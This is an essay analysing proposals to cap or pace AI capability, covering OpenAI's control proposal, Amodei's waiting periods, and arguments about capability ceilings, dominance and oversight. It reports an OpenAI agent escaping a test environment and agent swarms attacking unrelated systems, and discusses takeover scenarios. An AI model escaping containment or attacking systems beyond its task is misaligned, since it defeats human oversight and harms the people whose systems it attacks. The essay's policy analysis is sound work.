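OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* starts from the belief that AI should give people more power and leave them in control. Altman and Brockman see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

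The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

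Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment, and that the pause put the company at a real disadvantage to its competitors.

The proposal gives no figure for the first limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI took a similar position in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023. The company wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI but did not yet know how they could do so.

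Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too strong in principle, since a drug regulator sets no maximum number of medicines but still keeps many that fail their tests off the market. In practice, though, Downes will be right unless somebody defines a safety test that a model could clearly fail. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about a technology his own company is building.

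Mowshowitz welcomes perplexity as one measure among several. It would be a poor basis for a limit set relative to human performance, because people predict text worse than even fairly small language models do. It also doesn't capture abilities that models gain after pretraining, or measure how fast a model runs or how many copies a company makes. Brock's objection to treating intelligence as a quantity doesn't apply to perplexity, but a limit on perplexity would directly restrict only text prediction.

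### Caps and speed limits

People in the AI industry had discussed a cap eight weeks earlier at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials, non-profit leaders and a few journalists. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers thought it might be necessary to limit how intelligent future systems become. The speakers gave few details, and the conference rules prevented Newton from naming them. He suggests that governments or companies could restrict the use of advanced models in AI research, limit a system's computing power or the number of copies it may run, or block the release of models above a certain level. He writes that no company or country could impose such limits alone, and that the US government opposes them.

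A speed limit, by contrast, restricts how fast AI improves. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time for safety research. A delay in 2023 would have achieved little, he argues, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

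A few hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess risks, allow testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The law would also pace AI development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One such limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic will start with 14.

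Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour when they should stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, less than the 3.6 months METR's time horizons have been taking to double. Six of the waits proposed for the law would add 360 to 540 days. The real delay could be shorter in both cases, because older models could keep doing research during the waits.

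Other companies and governments had already disagreed in September about slowing down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. But *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, the US president and the Chinese authorities dismissed such fears about safety.

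### When a chosen limit has an effect

A cap on an ability has an effect only if AI would otherwise pass it. If the cap is above the natural ceiling on that ability, it prevents no harm and sacrifices no benefits, though enforcing it still takes effort. If the cap is below the ceiling, people avoid the dangers of the abilities between the two but also give up their benefits.

Newton similarly writes that the importance of a cap depends on whether the current design of AI models can produce superintelligence. If it cannot, that is a practical limit, which a new design could remove. Someone who expects today's models to level off could therefore still want a cap for later designs.

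OpenAI's leaders do not expect AI to stop near the human level. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that research results in mid-2023 convinced him that machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" would appear in his lifetime. A speed limit can be useful under a weaker assumption, that AI has important room left to improve and might do so faster than people can prepare.

### If ceilings are near the human level

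Even if AI can never think much better than the best people, it could still work faster, and a company could run as many copies as it could afford. A million copies working around the clock at ten times human speed would do as much work in a year as about 44 million full-time employees.

The main dangers would then come from the number of copies, their speed and the people who control them. A criminal group could attempt far more frauds and cyberattacks than it could with human staff, and a government could read everyone's messages. People could still understand individual outputs, so the difficulty in supervising the copies would be the amount of work to check. Even if checking a piece of work took a tenth as long as doing it, 4.4 million people would have to work full time to check everything the million copies produced.

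OpenAI's proposed limit would do little about these dangers, because each copy could stay below it. Restrictions on computing power or the number of copies would help more, as would ordinary computer security. The September argument for slowing down already relies partly on the number of copies. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as the one in the OpenAI incident could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This would not obviously require better thinking than a good human hacker's.

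### If ceilings are far above it

The argument about dominance starts with a company whose AI is slightly better than its rivals' at AI research. The company uses that AI to build a better one, which does still better research. If progress speeds up enough as ability rises, the company's lead grows.

As an example, suppose that ability I grows at a rate equal to its own square, so that an AI twice as able improves four times as fast. Starting from I(0), its ability after a time t is

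I(t) = I(0) / (1 − I(0) × t).

If the leader starts with an ability of 1.1 and a rival starts at 1.0, then at t = 0.9 the leader has reached 110 and the rival 10, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. If ability grew by a fixed percentage each year instead, the leader would stay 10% ahead. With a ceiling at 1.5, the leader would slow down first and the rival would catch up.

A high ceiling therefore makes dominance possible but doesn't guarantee it. Progress may not accelerate in this way, and rivals can copy methods, hire staff or steal a model. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told OpenAI employees in October about three possible outcomes for AI, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI.

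Human oversight may also fail if AI becomes capable enough. *Davidmanheim's Shortform* (Davidmanheim, 2025) distinguishes bounded superintelligence from superintelligence that could grow until people cannot understand it. It gives chess as an example of the bounded kind, because people can still follow most of what AlphaZero does in a game. They cannot assume they would be able to follow an AI's plan for reorganising an economy, and no proof checker could verify the plan for them.

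People who accept this reasoning have to act while they can still supervise AI. This is the strongest argument for OpenAI's choice of monitoring as the first threshold. It is also why Häggström wants to stop altogether, since he thinks nobody knows when AI will pass beyond supervision.

### If ceilings differ between domains

The height of the ceiling matters less for policy in areas where greater ability brings little power. An AI that could forecast the weather perfectly for a month would be very useful to farmers, but that would not give it control over anyone. An AI that could break into most computers, however, could take money, secrets and more computing power within hours.

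Policy should then start with the domains in which an advantage quickly turns into power. Computer security is one, because banks, hospitals and power stations depend on software. AI research is another, since an AI that is better at research could raise AI's ability in many other domains. Persuasion may matter in a close election even if the ceiling is not far above the best human debaters. An AI that designs drugs would usually have to wait years for trials before it could profit from a discovery, but the same knowledge could help someone make a biological weapon much sooner.

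A single cap on intelligence low enough to prevent dangerous hacking might also rule out useful mathematics, while a cap high enough to allow the mathematics might also allow the hacking. Restrictions on particular uses would be more precise, but they would be difficult to maintain if permitted and prohibited uses relied on the same general skills. Companies would also have to test for each dangerous ability separately, and could miss one.

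### Whether danger requires a high ceiling

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to far surpass people, but their case for danger does not rest entirely on that. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they argue that being much better than people in only one or two respects may give AI a decisive advantage, and that even small advantages can grow very quickly. They mention the Spanish conquistadors, who overthrew much larger societies although their brains were no different. AI would also never sleep, and it could copy itself, and the copies could share their experiences.

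Besides better technology and planning, Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of indigenous allies alongside about a thousand Spaniards when he took the Aztec capital in 1521, and smallpox had already killed a large part of the city's population. The example therefore doesn't show that a small intellectual advantage is enough by itself. But it does show that one group can conquer another without being more intelligent, and an AI could also look for allies.

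In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in institutions. They expect AI's large effects on society to take decades, because people and organisations change slowly. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents than restrict who can build powerful AI.

Defences can improve as AI does, because defenders can use the same models. A software company can have thousands of agents look for flaws and repair them before attackers find them. If ceilings are low, the attackers' AI cannot be much cleverer than the defenders', and large companies and governments can usually afford more copies than criminals can.

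The weakness of relying on resilience is speed. A hospital may need weeks to test and install a software fix that an AI wrote in an hour, while a criminal can exploit the flaw immediately. Slow institutions delay AI's defences as well as its benefits, but they don't delay attackers who ignore their rules. Hospitals could learn to install fixes faster, but in many places that would take years, so even people who rely on resilience have a reason to favour some delay in AI development.

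Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI could do great harm without far exceeding human intelligence, but it is much less clear that such an AI could overpower humanity. The lower the ceiling on intelligence, the better the chance that well-prepared institutions could contain the harm, because no attacker's AI could think much better than their own.

### The Capability Caution Principle

One of the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines from a 2017 conference in California, states that, because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2017) interprets this to mean that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits until there is evidence of what AI can achieve.

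That goes further than the principle. The claim that AI has no upper limits is also a strong assumption. Someone who follows the principle literally would plan for several possibilities, including a ceiling close to the human level.

The experts Conn interviewed agreed with the principle for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy compared AI safety to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case, and argued that people who prepare for maximally capable AI "will still be in great shape" if they are wrong. Guruduth Banavar of IBM wanted to avoid assuming limits because that might hold back useful AI. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also agreed, but worried that talk of imminent superhuman AI would distract people from job losses and from terrorists who misuse AI.

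Yampolskiy's argument is strongest for precautions that require little sacrifice or are useful anyway, such as better computer security. It is weaker for a cap, because if AI turned out to be safe, people would have given up its benefits unnecessarily.

### The cost of stopping early

The benefits people expect from AI also depend on where they think its ceilings are. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so in his view each year of delay may mean many more deaths. Someone who expects AI to level off near the ability of the best human scientists would expect smaller benefits, though millions of fast copies could still speed up research.

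Expecting less from AI does not necessarily make delay more attractive, because it often goes with a lower estimate of the danger. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of the world's total, but might also kill everyone. Counting only the roughly 8.3 billion people alive now, a one-year delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. Now suppose ceilings are low, so that AI would prevent only 2 million deaths a year and its worst plausible disaster would kill 50 million people. The delay would then have to cut the chance of that disaster by more than 4 percentage points.

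These figures are invented, and they leave out future generations and every benefit other than longer lives. They also apply to a temporary delay. A permanent cap that gave up 10 million lives a year would give up a billion over a century, so justifying it would require a far larger reduction in risk. The difference between a fixed cap and OpenAI's evolving limits is therefore important, provided that somebody raises the limits when the safeguards are ready.

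A cap would also prevent more progress in some fields than in others. If clinical trials are already the slowest part of drug development, an AI somewhat better than today's best chemists might provide most of the benefit that any AI could for years. Pure mathematics has no such wait, so every increase in ability could bring new results almost immediately. Francesca Rossi, another IBM researcher Conn interviewed, sees no upper limit to what people and AI could achieve together. If she is right, a cap on AI would eventually limit human achievement as well.

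### What would still divide people

Even if everyone agreed on exactly how capable AI could become in every domain, they would still disagree about who should decide how capable it is allowed to become. Karpf questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself and wants society to stop giving Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so much power. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, which gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious even if he is sincere.

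Knowing the upper limits of AI capability would not show how well companies can control an AI below those limits. Amodei believes that careful companies can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Häggström thinks the danger is already too great to continue. They disagree about how much safety research can achieve in the available time, and could do so even if they accepted the same estimate of AI's eventual ability.

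Agreeing on where the ceiling lies would not make countries trust each other either. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He hopes for an agreement with China, but also wants to keep restricting exports to it. A government that expected the other side to cheat might refuse to slow down, whatever it believed about ceilings, and believing the ceiling was very high would make it more afraid of losing the race.

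Some of the disagreement is about values. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Someone with a fatal disease might accept a greater risk of losing that control in return for a cure. Two people who agreed on every fact about AI could still disagree about whether the patient's choice should bind everyone else.
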